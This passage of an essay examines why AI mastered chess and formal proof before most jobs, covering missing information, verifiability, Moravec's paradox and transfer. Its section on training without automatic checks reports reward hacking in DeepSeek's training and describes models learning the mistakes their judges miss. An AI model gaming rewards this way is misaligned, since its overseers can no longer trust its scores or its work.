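The second line concerns the points s where the zeta function equals zero. It excludes the negative even numbers, where the function is known to be zero, and s = 1, where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign one. At every other zero, the real part of s must be one half. The November 2026 release also included a proof of a generalised hypothesis about related functions. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the statements of everything proved in the release take up twenty-odd lines.

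The first formal proof shrank from 17 million lines to about 76,000 within five days, so its original length is a poor guide to how much information a proof has to contain. Some of that length reflects the route Alpöge and Claude happened to take, though any valid proof would have been enough. Rubinstein notes that the people who shortened it also produced a more readable 300,000-line edition, so they did not always want the shortest text.

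An answer can be short and still be hard to find. The map that refuted the Jacobian conjecture fits on three lines, but nobody found it for decades.

### How computation makes information usable

These results seem to leave a puzzle about learning. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play chess better than any human from the rules and a short training procedure, without seeing a human game. In Kolmogorov's sense it gained almost no information, because applying a fixed procedure $f$ to an object $x$ can add no more than the length of the procedure's own description:

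$$K(f(x))\le K(x)+K(f)+c$$

Yet the trained program stores megabytes of numbers, which reflect things like openings, tactics and the relative value of the pieces. Finzi and colleagues argue that the puzzle comes from assuming a learner with unlimited time. Such a learner could work out everything from the rules whenever it needed to, so it would gain nothing from those numbers, but a real learner has limited time and gains a great deal from them.

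Their alternative measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. For data $X$ and a time limit $T$, they consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit. They choose the program $P^*$ that minimises the sum of two lengths. One is the length of the program. The other is the average number of bits needed to specify the data with the program's help. Then

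$$S_T(X)=|P^*|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right]$$

where $S_T$ is the epiplexity and $H_T$ is what still looks random to this learner.

The researchers tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits can specify one. The researchers applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Under rule 15 the rows followed a simple repeating pattern, which the models learned quickly. Under rule 30 the models made no progress, as if the last row were random. Under rule 54 they kept improving with more computing power, which meant they were learning a lot of structure. The three rules are equally short and took the same computation to apply, but the models had very different amounts to learn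 from each.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained some models on real chess games written as the moves followed by the final position, and others on the same games with the position first. Both formats contain the same facts, but calculating the position from the moves is simple, while predicting the moves from the position requires working out how it might have arisen. With enough computing power, the models trained on the position first learned more structure, although their data was also less predictable for them.

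Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner picks up, but not whether that structure is useful for any particular task. It helps explain how a machine can keep learning for a long time from a few hundred bytes of rules. Similarly, old axioms already imply new theorems, but nobody can use those theorems until a mathematician derives them.

### Requests that leave out the facts

*Model intelligence is no longer the constraint for automation*, an essay from 2025, compares an Olympiad problem with an ordinary office request. The Olympiad problem is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2,025 by 2,025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. These conditions fully specify the problem, and the answer is 2,112. The problem was the only one of that year's six that the gold-medal AI systems failed to solve.

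The office request is to write slides for a board meeting. A capable secondary-school student could type them, but the right content depends on the company's strategy, how many months its money will last, which risks worry the directors, what they heard at the last meeting and which subjects to avoid. These facts are in documents, inboxes and people's heads. The essay argues that a model ten times as intelligent with the same information would produce only slightly better slides.

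Suppose, as a simplified case, that the right slides depend on ten yes-or-no facts known only to the client, such as whether the directors have already heard that the largest customer is leaving. The facts are independent and each answer is equally likely, so there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ equally likely combinations, each calling for different slides. A solver who cannot ask or look anything up has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, however well it reasons. The facts amount to only ten bits, far fewer than the 149 in a chess position, but the solver has not been given them.

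Background knowledge improves the odds of guessing all ten facts correctly. A solver that knows enough about similar companies to guess each fact correctly 90% of the time gets all ten right with probability $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$. Asking about four of them and guessing the other six raises this to $0.9^6\approx0.53$. Asking about all ten, or finding them in the files, removes the need to guess. The most important skill here is gathering information, which includes knowing which ten facts to ask about.

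More thinking cannot replace the questions. If $W$ stands for the private facts, $X$ for the request and $Y$ for anything that the solver computes from the request, then

$$I(Y;W)\le I(X;W)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies it to models that train on data they have generated themselves, and stresses that it holds only while the process is closed. Random choices inside the process do not help, because they have nothing to do with $W$. A signal from outside does help if it depends on $W$, and the client's reply to an email is such a signal.

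Real requests are usually easier to satisfy than this example suggests. Slides that get nine facts out of ten right may still be useful, but the calculation counts them as a failure. Real facts are also connected, so a solver that reasons well can use one answer to settle several questions. For example, if the company has just lost its largest customer, its money will probably run out sooner.

IBM Research's *What happens when information theory accounts for reasoning?* describes a theory of communication that IBM researchers built on this second point. A sender who knows that the receiver can reason may leave out whatever follows from the rest of the message, and so needs fewer bits. This is a good reason to expect that skill at deduction, which proof demands, should help with office work too. A better reasoner may need to ask the client three questions instead of ten, but neither chess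 nor writing proofs in Lean gives it practice at deciding whom to ask. The same researchers found that correcting a receiver's mistaken belief can take far more communication than filling a gap, so a solver that guesses confidently may create extra work for the client.

A reader commenting on the 2025 essay objected that people also receive vague and incomplete instructions, and manage by making inferences and revising their work after feedback. The objection is fair against the view that only machines are weakened by missing information. A brilliant consultant on the first day of a contract also does not know what the directors heard last month. The finance director's assistant would produce better slides than the consultant because the assistant was at the meeting, not because the assistant reasons better.

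### Local and tacit knowledge

Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), criticised the idea that running an economy is mainly a matter of calculation. If somebody had all the relevant information about people's preferences and the available resources, he wrote, "the problem which remains is purely one of logic". But nobody has all of it, because much of it is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", scattered among millions of people. One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty.

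Hayek was arguing against central planning, but his objection also applies to a solver that cannot ask questions. Unlimited computing power would not give either the planner or the solver the information that other people hold. Asking may not be enough, because the shipper profits from knowing what others do not and has little reason to tell them. Hayek also showed that people can often act well on a summary of that information, such as a price. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. An AI system that buys materials can read the price too, so it does not need to know everything that buyers and sellers know.

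Other knowledge is hard to pass on even when its owner wants to. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise one face among a million, but usually cannot explain how. A client may likewise reject a slide as wrong for the board without being able to state the rule it breaks, so nobody can include that rule in the problem statement.

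Tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle to machines than it once seemed. Computers learned to recognise faces from large collections of labelled photographs, without anyone having to state the rule. Machines may therefore be able to learn tacit knowledge wherever there are enough recorded examples of its use. A baker who judges dough by touch leaves hardly any, unless someone records what the dough felt like and how the bread turned out.

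Skycak, in *An LLM is like a Well-Read, Skilled Junior*, thinks that senior work depends heavily on non-public context that people acquire only through years of practice. In this account, a talented junior who takes on a senior project is likely to produce something that works technically but does not solve the real problem, and may not notice. Skycak guesses that 99% of senior work lies between brainstorming and carrying out a fully specified plan. The point about context does not depend on that figure, which is one person's impression, or on the accompanying complaint that AI coding tools fail on anything unusual, which is out of date.

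Sometimes nobody knows the missing fact yet. *Sutton's Big World Hypothesis*, a blog post about a talk by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, gives the example of a laboratory trial that takes six months. A model that reasons faster still has to wait for the result, unless it can find a quicker experiment or predict the outcome from existing data.

### Limits of the distinction

A problem can be stated briefly only to a reader who already has the relevant background. The one-line Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis uses `riemannZeta`, which Mathlib defines elsewhere. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes a whole project to add the theory of this function and its relatives to the library. Without that library, a complete statement would be much longer. Similarly, an office request such as "the usual slides for Tuesday" may be a complete statement of the problem to an assistant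 who has prepared every board meeting for ten years. Mathematics has an advantage because its library is public and each definition in it means the same to everyone, whereas the assistant's background is specific to one company and took ten years to acquire.

Some problems that can be stated briefly are too hard for any computer to solve in practice, such as perfect play at chess on a board of 1,000 by 1,000 squares. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess generalised to a board of $n$ by $n$ squares is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. No program can therefore determine the winner in every such position within a time that grows only as a fixed power of $n$. The result does not apply directly to the ordinary board, whose size is fixed, and a program can beat every human without playing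 perfectly.

Whether a solver lacks computation or information depends partly on how much computing power it has. An encrypted message, for example, may completely determine the original text, so a solver with unlimited time could recover it without the key. For a real solver, the text is as inaccessible as information it was never given. Finzi and colleagues prove a related result about pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random key into a long string. The key and a short program determine every bit of the string, but it looks almost completely random to a learner with a realistic time limit and no key.

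A task can require a great deal of information and still be within reach of AI, as translation shows. A translator has to know tens of thousands of words, along with idioms, grammar and much about the world, and nobody has found a short program that captures all this. Most of this information was public, so AI models could learn it from enormous amounts of text. Translation remains difficult when it depends on information that is in neither the source text nor public knowledge. For example, a translator putting "my cousin is coming to dinner" from a letter into French must choose between *cousin* (male) and *cousine* (female). If the rest of the letter gives no clue, even the best translator has to ask or guess.

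Businesses can supply some of their missing information in the same way. The 2025 essay recommends recording meetings and decisions, moving data out of spreadsheets on individual computers, and documenting what each table contains. It also expresses hope for longer context windows, which determine how much text a model can take in at once, and for memory that carries over between tasks. In the ten-facts example, if the company's files provide seven of the facts and the solver guesses each of the other three with 90% accuracy, it gets all ten right about 73% of the time, without any improvement in its reasoning.

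The essay argued that a company probably could not run mostly on AI agents built on 2025 models, because people would have to keep the instructions and information up to date for thousands of interdependent tasks. Agents can now do some of this upkeep themselves by searching files and asking staff questions. But the records will still have gaps, because people deliberately leave some things out. For example, meeting minutes are unlikely to mention that two directors have stopped speaking to each other, which anyone deciding which of them should present the budget needs to know.

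## Why machines mastered chess and proof before most jobs

A machine that has every relevant fact still has to learn how to use them. Chess and proof are unusually easy to learn by practice, because a program can score each attempt and the machine can start another at once. A café owner can't practice running a café this way. A rival explanation is that evolution never selected people for skill at chess or proof, so human performance was easier for machines to surpass.

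### How AlphaZero learned chess

AlphaZero began with a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, all set at random. Given a position $s$, the network produces two things:

$$(\mathbf{p},v)=f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers, $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each legal move, and $v$ is a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At first both are worthless. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how self-play improved them:

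1. The program looks ahead from the current position along many lines of play. It favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good forecasts, and that it has not yet tried much.
2. It chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one. These shares form a second list of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1.
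4. Training adjusts the network to bring $v$ closer to $z$ and $\mathbf{p}$ closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The fourth step minimises

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises bad forecasts, the second penalises disagreement with the search, and the third keeps the adjustable numbers from growing too large. Suppose the network gives a rook move 10%, but the search explores the positions that follow and spends 60% of its tries on that move. Training then pushes the 10% up towards 60%. If the network forecast 0.2 and the player lost, the squared error is $(-1-0.2)^2=1.44$, and training lowers the forecast for similar positions. The network gradually learns to predict what the search would find, which makes the next search better.

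AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, after four hours of training. It could practise an enormous amount in that time because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also discovered on its own the twelve openings that people play most often.

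Self-play kept the difficulty suited to the learner, because the opponent was always about as strong. The same method worked for Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but each game needed its own network. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

### How AI learned mathematics

Mathematics has no opponent that improves along with the learner, so somebody has to supply problems of suitable difficulty. People had written little mathematics in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. For its 2024 system AlphaProof, Google DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million ordinary problems into formal statements. A second network then searched for a proof or a disproof of each, using AlphaZero's algorithm with steps in Lean in place of moves. The network trained on every proof that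 Lean accepted and could then attempt harder problems. Even a mistranslated problem could be useful, because it could usually still be proved or disproved.

AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and a separate geometry system solved a fourth, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into a formal language by hand. The students had nine hours in all, while the systems took up to three days on some problems. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest on variations of the problems that it generated itself.

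The Chinese company DeepSeek used a simpler method, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that did without Lean. It trained a language model on questions in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program compared each final answer with the correct one, or ran the code on test cases, and also rewarded attempts that followed the required format. Training then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

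$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}$$

Attempts with a positive $A_i$ become more likely, and those with a negative $A_i$ become less likely. If four of the 16 attempts are correct and only correctness counts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an $A_i$ of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, they all receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions that the model can already answer some of the time.

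After about 5.3 million attempts, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also wrote longer solutions and went back over its steps more often, though it was rewarded only for the answer and the format. This check gives the full reward to a faulty argument that reaches the correct answer, whereas the proof checker Lean would reject it.

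Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a year-end review that this kind of training had become a standard stage in making a language model. Programs that prove theorems in Lean mostly still learn from a pass or fail on the finished proof, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). Earlier programs combined the trained model with a separate search through possible steps, but some later ones use the model's own reasoning to explore those steps.

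Other proof systems are general models with good tools. According to Clark's newsletter *Import AI 442*, Numina-Lean-Agent solved every problem in the 2025 Putnam, a North American mathematics contest for undergraduates. It used standard models that could run Lean, search for theorems and query other models when stuck. By November 2026 researchers were also preparing models for such work at an intermediate stage of training, as in *daVinci-Prover* (2026). By then, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had completed a well-known list of 100 theorems to formalise, a benchmark that had lasted 20 years (Xena's *FLT* (2026)).

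### How much feedback a shop provides

Software can check even an enormous proof quickly, and practice problems are far smaller. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker went through the entire 17-million-line proof in under 28 minutes.

The following figures are invented to show the difference in scale. If 1,000 machines each check a proof every ten seconds, day and night, they produce

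$$1{,}000\times\frac{86{,}400}{10}=8{,}640{,}000$$

results a day. If 1,000 shops are each judged on their quarterly profit, they produce

$$\frac{1{,}000\times4}{365}\approx11$$

The machines get about 790,000 times as many.

Profit is also a much noisier signal than Lean's check of a proof. Suppose a new pricing policy raises profit by 2%, while profits vary between shops by 20% (one standard deviation) for unrelated reasons. By the standard formula for comparing two averages, an experiment needs about 1,570 results under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The 1,000 shops would take more than nine months to produce enough results to test this one policy.

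A shop does have faster signals, such as daily sales, but they are a less reliable guide because an owner can raise sales by selling everything at a loss. The stronger objection is that people learn to run shops without millions of results. In an August 2025 post reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Karpathy wrote that people probably do not use reinforcement learning for intellectual problems at all. He thought they had much more efficient ways of learning, which nobody had yet properly invented for machines. If somebody does, the number of signals will matter much less.

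### The claim that AI improves fastest where results can be checked

Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, generalises from chess, mathematics and code. He argues that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether computers would take over a task was whether somebody could specify it as a fixed procedure, as with much of bookkeeping. He argues that the best predictor now is whether a program can check the result, because a system can then practise. To practise, the system must be able to start afresh, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. Otherwise it has to learn by imitation or benefit from skills it acquired elsewhere. Karpathy thinks this explains why AI's abilities are so uneven. His examples of what can be verified include the amount of time people spend watching videos, so commercial work can also qualify.

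The AI researcher Jason Wei makes a similar claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Some answers, such as a sudoku solution, are much easier to check than to find. Others are harder to check, such as a proposed diet of bison and broccoli, which would take years to test for its health effects. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

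Wei gives five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. A proof in Lean meets the first four but not the fifth, because a nearly correct proof scores no better than nonsense. Wei notes, however, that averaging over many problems gives a graded score.

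Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and AI has solved most of them. This is limited support because, as Wei notes, researchers choose benchmarks that are easy to check, which leaves few hard-to-check ones for comparison. The law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve," so a problem that stays unsolved doesn't disprove it.

Checking work may be harder than Wei suggests. He says any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay on how far people can trust work they have not done themselves, argues that most household goods have flaws that buyers never notice but would gladly pay to remove. A website can appear to work while leaking its users' passwords. If customers overlook such faults, training a system on their approval will not teach it to avoid them.

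The claim is also too narrow, because a system may need a check only while it trains. *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as code with test cases, from new problems that resemble old ones with known answers. Accounting software could practise on past tax returns that auditors have corrected, then prepare one that nobody has checked. This works only if the skill carries over from the old returns to the new one. Barnett and Hilton's forecasts about jobs rest on the same mechanism, so they depend on skills carrying over in a similar way, on a larger scale.

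### What a proof checker does not check

Lean does not check whether a formal statement matches the theorem in a paper, and in dozens of OpenAI's October papers it did not match. A commenter on the mathematical network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), suspected that the paper on the homotopy hypothesis was one of them.

Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem was worth proving. It would accept a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A system that chose its own problems and earned a reward for every accepted proof could collect millions of rewards by proving simple sums. AlphaProof and DeepSeek's model avoided this because people had written most of their training problems for a reason, such as a contest. The training material therefore already reflected human judgement about which problems were interesting.

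Choosing definitions takes the same judgement, because a valid definition can still be awkward for everybody who builds on it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcome AI's new ability but worry about calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. Done poorly, they write, this would at best waste resources and would more likely "do lasting damage". Such choices resemble a manager's decision about what staff should work on.

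### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. His explanation was that natural selection had hundreds of millions of years to improve sight and movement, but abstract reasoning is recent and people are not very good at it.

*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Newman, 2025) considers how well human brains are suited to chess. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a few million simple operations, which a phone can do in a fraction of a second but a person would need weeks to finish. Chess lies between tasks like this and tasks that brains do well. Brains are fairly good at recognising its complicated patterns but bad at working through thousands of lines, so Deep Blue needed 480 special chips to win narrowly.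 Newman thinks computers outclassed people only when programs added neural networks to calculation. That date seems too late, since Silver and colleagues describe two decades of steady progress beyond human level by programs with hand-made formulas.

Ege Erdil, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, refined the explanation in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). A skill's age alone does not explain how hard it is to automate, since basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil adds that, for a skill to be hard to automate, getting better at it must also have greatly helped people to survive and have children. This pressure makes nearly everybody good at the skill. People then underrate its difficulty, because they judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers exceed the rest. Mathematics looks harder than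 walking because people differ much more in how well they do it.

Erdil turned this into a rough rule that AI should take over a task sooner when the gap between the best people and the median person with equal training is larger. In December 2024 he expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, novels, music and substantial parts of senior management among the first. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to follow later. He called the picture speculative, and also took into account how much training data a field has.

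### Telling the two explanations apart

Success at chess and proof fits both explanations, so it cannot decide between them. Tasks on which they disagree are more informative.

| | A program can check the result | Only people or time can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Recent human skill | Chess, formal proof: both predict early success | Company strategy: Moravec's paradox predicts early success, verifiability late |
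| Ancient human skill | Walking over rough ground: verifiability predicts early success, Moravec's paradox late | Calming a frightened child: both predict late success |

Fluent writing is a recent skill in evolutionary terms, and no program can reliably check whether an essay is good. Yet language models learned to write fluently by imitating an enormous amount of text, before anyone had built a robot that could move like a person. This supports Erdil's version and shows that AI can learn a skill without an automatic check.

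Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory also fits the verifiability explanation poorly. People designed both its search and its method of judging positions, rather than having it learn from millions of games against itself. The victory therefore fits Karpathy's older criterion, whether people can specify the task. The exact rules of chess mattered because they let the machine look ahead without error.

The best evidence for verifiability comes from DeepSeek, because it compares the same model before and after scored practice. The model's AIME score rose fivefold, which the evolutionary history of mathematics cannot explain because it did not change. The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, also did better than about 96% of human contestants on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, but improved little on its predecessor at ordinary software engineering. DeepSeek said that software engineering tests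 took too long to run, so the model had got little practice at it. Contest programming and software engineering are equally recent skills, so Moravec's paradox does not explain the difference. This is one company's account of one model, but comparisons like this can separate the two explanations.

A similar experiment on an ancient skill would be an even stronger test. Researchers could give a robot millions of scored attempts at folding laundry in a realistic simulator. If it became as good as people within weeks, lack of practice was the main obstacle. If it stayed clumsy, that would support Moravec's explanation. An AI that became excellent at company strategy before anybody found a quick way to score strategies would be evidence against the verifiability explanation.

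### Training without an automatic check

If automatic checks fully explained why machines mastered chess and proof first, AI could still learn other work once someone built substitutes for those checks. DeepSeek tried one such substitute in 2025, a reward model, which is trained to score answers. The company collected 66,000 pairs of answers to general questions, used another of its models to pick the better answer in each pair, and trained the reward model on those choices. It then used the reward model's scores as rewards in training DeepSeek-R1.

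On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, the model's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 during the final stage of training, which included these rewards. On ArenaHard, a similar test, it rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Mathematics scores changed little, because the model had already done most of its practice in mathematics. Language models judge the answers in both helpfulness tests, and DeepSeek had gathered its preference data using ArenaHard's prompt format. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to write answers that such judges score highly.

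DeepSeek used this reward for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with it led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. The company still considered large-scale reinforcement learning an open problem for tasks like writing, where it had no dependable reward.

When good attempts at a task are rare, the judge that rewards them has to be very reliable. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 is good, and that the judge approves every good attempt and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 attempts it approves one good one and about ten bad ones, so roughly 90% of the rewards go to bad work. If half the attempts are good, the same judge approves 500 good ones and five bad ones. A mediocre judge can therefore help a system improve at what it already does well, but may mislead it on the tasks where it most needs help. Training makes this worse,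 because the system learns which mistakes the judge tends to miss.

In mathematics, one remedy is to convert informal work into a form that a program can check. Numina-Lean-Agent has a Gemini model draft a solution in ordinary language, then tries to write it in the formal language Lean. With two human experts working on and off for less than two weeks, it produced over 8,000 lines of code for the Brascamp–Lieb theorem. The method requires a formal language for the subject. Tax law has only a partial one, and running a café has none.

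Simulated workplaces supply another feature that most jobs lack, the chance to start again. A developer can build an office in software, with its emails, accounts and customers, and reset it after every attempt. DeepSeek-R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, but the company expected to fix this in its next version because practice environments for such tools were not hard to build. A year later, Numina's agent combined several tools, though it relied on general models rather than its own training. In August 2025, Karpathy was optimistic about environments because many companies could build them for different fields in parallel, but he distrusted reward functions. Both views seem reasonable for a simulated café. An AI could try a thousand price lists in an afternoon, but if the simulated regulars never got annoyed by price rises, it would learn to keep raising prices.

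Experts can also write a rubric, a list of specific points that good work should satisfy, and a model can then mark each attempt against it. Wei points out that preparing an answer key or test cases beforehand makes every later check take little effort. If an accountant spends two hours on a rubric for one tax return and a model applies it to 1,000 attempts, each result takes 7.2 seconds of the accountant's time. This brings the amount of feedback available much closer to what is available for proof. But the rubric contains only what the accountant thought of, and a model still has to judge whether a vague point, such as "explains the deduction clearly", has been met.

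A summary of a 2026 interview with Karpathy, carried by MarketNews, attributes AI's unevenness both to how verifiable a task is and to how much attention it gets in training. Work in mathematics and programming was easy to check, and laboratories were eager to train on it. A small trade might get a good rubric and a convincing simulator and still wait years for a company to decide it is worth the computing time.

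## Does skill at games or mathematics carry over to other tasks?

If practice at mathematics also made an AI system better at accounting, developers would have less need for a quick way to score accounting. Psychologists call it transfer when training on one task improves performance on another. Researchers can look for transfer directly by training people or machines on one task and testing them on a different one. They can also compare the scores of many AI models on many benchmarks, which helps predict one score from another but cannot show that one skill produced the other.

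### Chess lessons for children

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on tests of general cognitive ability. Several countries teach chess in schools, partly in the hope that the game itself makes children cleverer. But able people may be more likely to take up chess and do well at it. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to choose which children get lessons.

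The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled 24 studies that, according to *Your move*, covered 2,788 young people with chess lessons and 2,433 without. The lessons appeared to raise scores by 0.34 standard deviations overall and by 0.38 in mathematics. The gain in mathematics would lift an average pupil above about 65% of the pupils who had no lessons.

Nearly all these studies had only a passive control group, whose members carried on as usual. A new activity and an enthusiastic instructor can raise scores whatever the activity is. To rule this out, a study needs an active control group, whose members also take up something new, such as draughts. Only one of the chess studies had such a group, and it found an effect of 0.10. Music lessons, for which there is far more data, had an effect of 0.25 compared with passive groups and 0.03 compared with active ones.

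In a later analysis of several kinds of training, *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) estimated the effect of chess on other skills at 0.13 across nine samples. The estimate fell to 0.01 when they kept only samples with active control groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Only three samples remained, so the chess figure is weak evidence by itself, but training in working memory, music and video games followed the same pattern.

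*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017) reports two experiments that tested whether chess lessons improve pupils' mathematics. In the larger one, 233 Italian pupils aged about eight had 25 hours of chess, 25 hours of draughts or only their ordinary lessons. All then took a six-question mathematics test. After adjustment for age and earlier scores, the chess group averaged 1.64, the draughts group 1.75 and the remaining pupils 1.83, differences that chance could easily produce. The second experiment, with 52 pupils and Go in place of draughts, also found no significant benefit from chess.

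These experiments were small, and the larger one did not assign classes at random. Sala and Gobet describe a British trial that did. It compared 1,965 pupils who had a year of chess lessons with 1,900 who had none, and their results in national examinations a year later did not differ. The trial had no active control group to rule out enthusiasm as the cause of a benefit, but it found no benefit. *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills* concludes that lessons are associated with better mathematics results in the short term but not in the long term. It also warns that an active control can hide a real effect, because both activities might help for different reasons. That is unlikely in the larger Italian experiment, where pupils who were taught neither game did just as well.

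Sala and Gobet distinguish near transfer, between closely related skills, from far transfer, between loosely related ones. Near transfer is common; someone who can drive one car can drive another, for instance. Far transfer is rare, which they explain with an old theory that skill carries over to the extent that two tasks share elements. For example, chess masters rely on tens of thousands of remembered arrangements of pieces, and these don't help with arithmetic.

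A person's skill at chess is some evidence of general ability, mainly because people who play chess well also tend to be good at other things. This reasoning does not apply to a machine such as Deep Blue, which does not come from that population. The school experiments do not settle whether a machine's practice at chess carries over to other tasks, because 25 hours of lessons for an eight-year-old has little in common with millions of games.

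### Specialised engines and Chollet's argument

Chess engines are the clearest example of skill that does not carry over to other tasks. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) cites a rating of 3652 for Stockfish in April 2026, far above any human's, but Stockfish cannot do even simple tasks outside chess, such as adding up a restaurant bill. Engineers can reuse an engine's methods elsewhere, as Shannon had hoped, but they cannot transfer its skill. AlphaProof used AlphaZero's algorithm and still had to learn mathematics from mathematical problems.

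In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a single task is weak evidence of wider ability, because developers can raise it as far as they like by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. The score then reflects what they supplied as well as anything the system can do for itself. Chollet proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from the old. By this definition, a program that needs a hundred games to reach a given standard at chess is more intelligent than one that needs ten million, although they play equally well.

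Chollet also published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The scoring puzzles were hidden so that developers could not train on them. In December 2024 a version of OpenAI's general model o3 scored 87.5% on a hidden set from the original test, on which the company's GPT-4o had scored about 5%. Some of this skill came from training on public ARC puzzles and from using an enormous amount of computing for the top score. But each hidden puzzle had its own rule, so o3 also had to adapt to new problems, and Chollet accepted that it could.

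Chollet's argument still holds for a chess score taken alone. It matters less for a general model, because anyone can test the same model on accounting, translation and programming instead of guessing from its chess. The argument also doesn't show that AI can't do most jobs. An employer has no reason to care how efficiently a system learned bookkeeping if it keeps the books properly. If developers could train systems to be skilled at every paid task, broad automation would not require intelligence in Chollet's sense. But they would have to pay for training on each task separately, and transfer between tasks would reduce that cost.

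### Training language models on games

A language model can practise a game in words and then answer questions on other subjects, so researchers can test it for transfer in a way they cannot test Stockfish. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a very small form of poker) and a simple negotiation game. Each model played against itself and received a reward only when a game ended. The researchers then gave it eight tests, six in mathematics, one in science and one covering many academic subjects. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate a stronger model's play in 25,000 games. The table gives average scores in per cent.

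| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on three children's-level games, with no mathematics, produced a gain of 10.5 points, which is much more transfer than in the school experiments. Most of that gain did not require all three games, since Qwen3-4B reached 43.4 after training on the poker alone.

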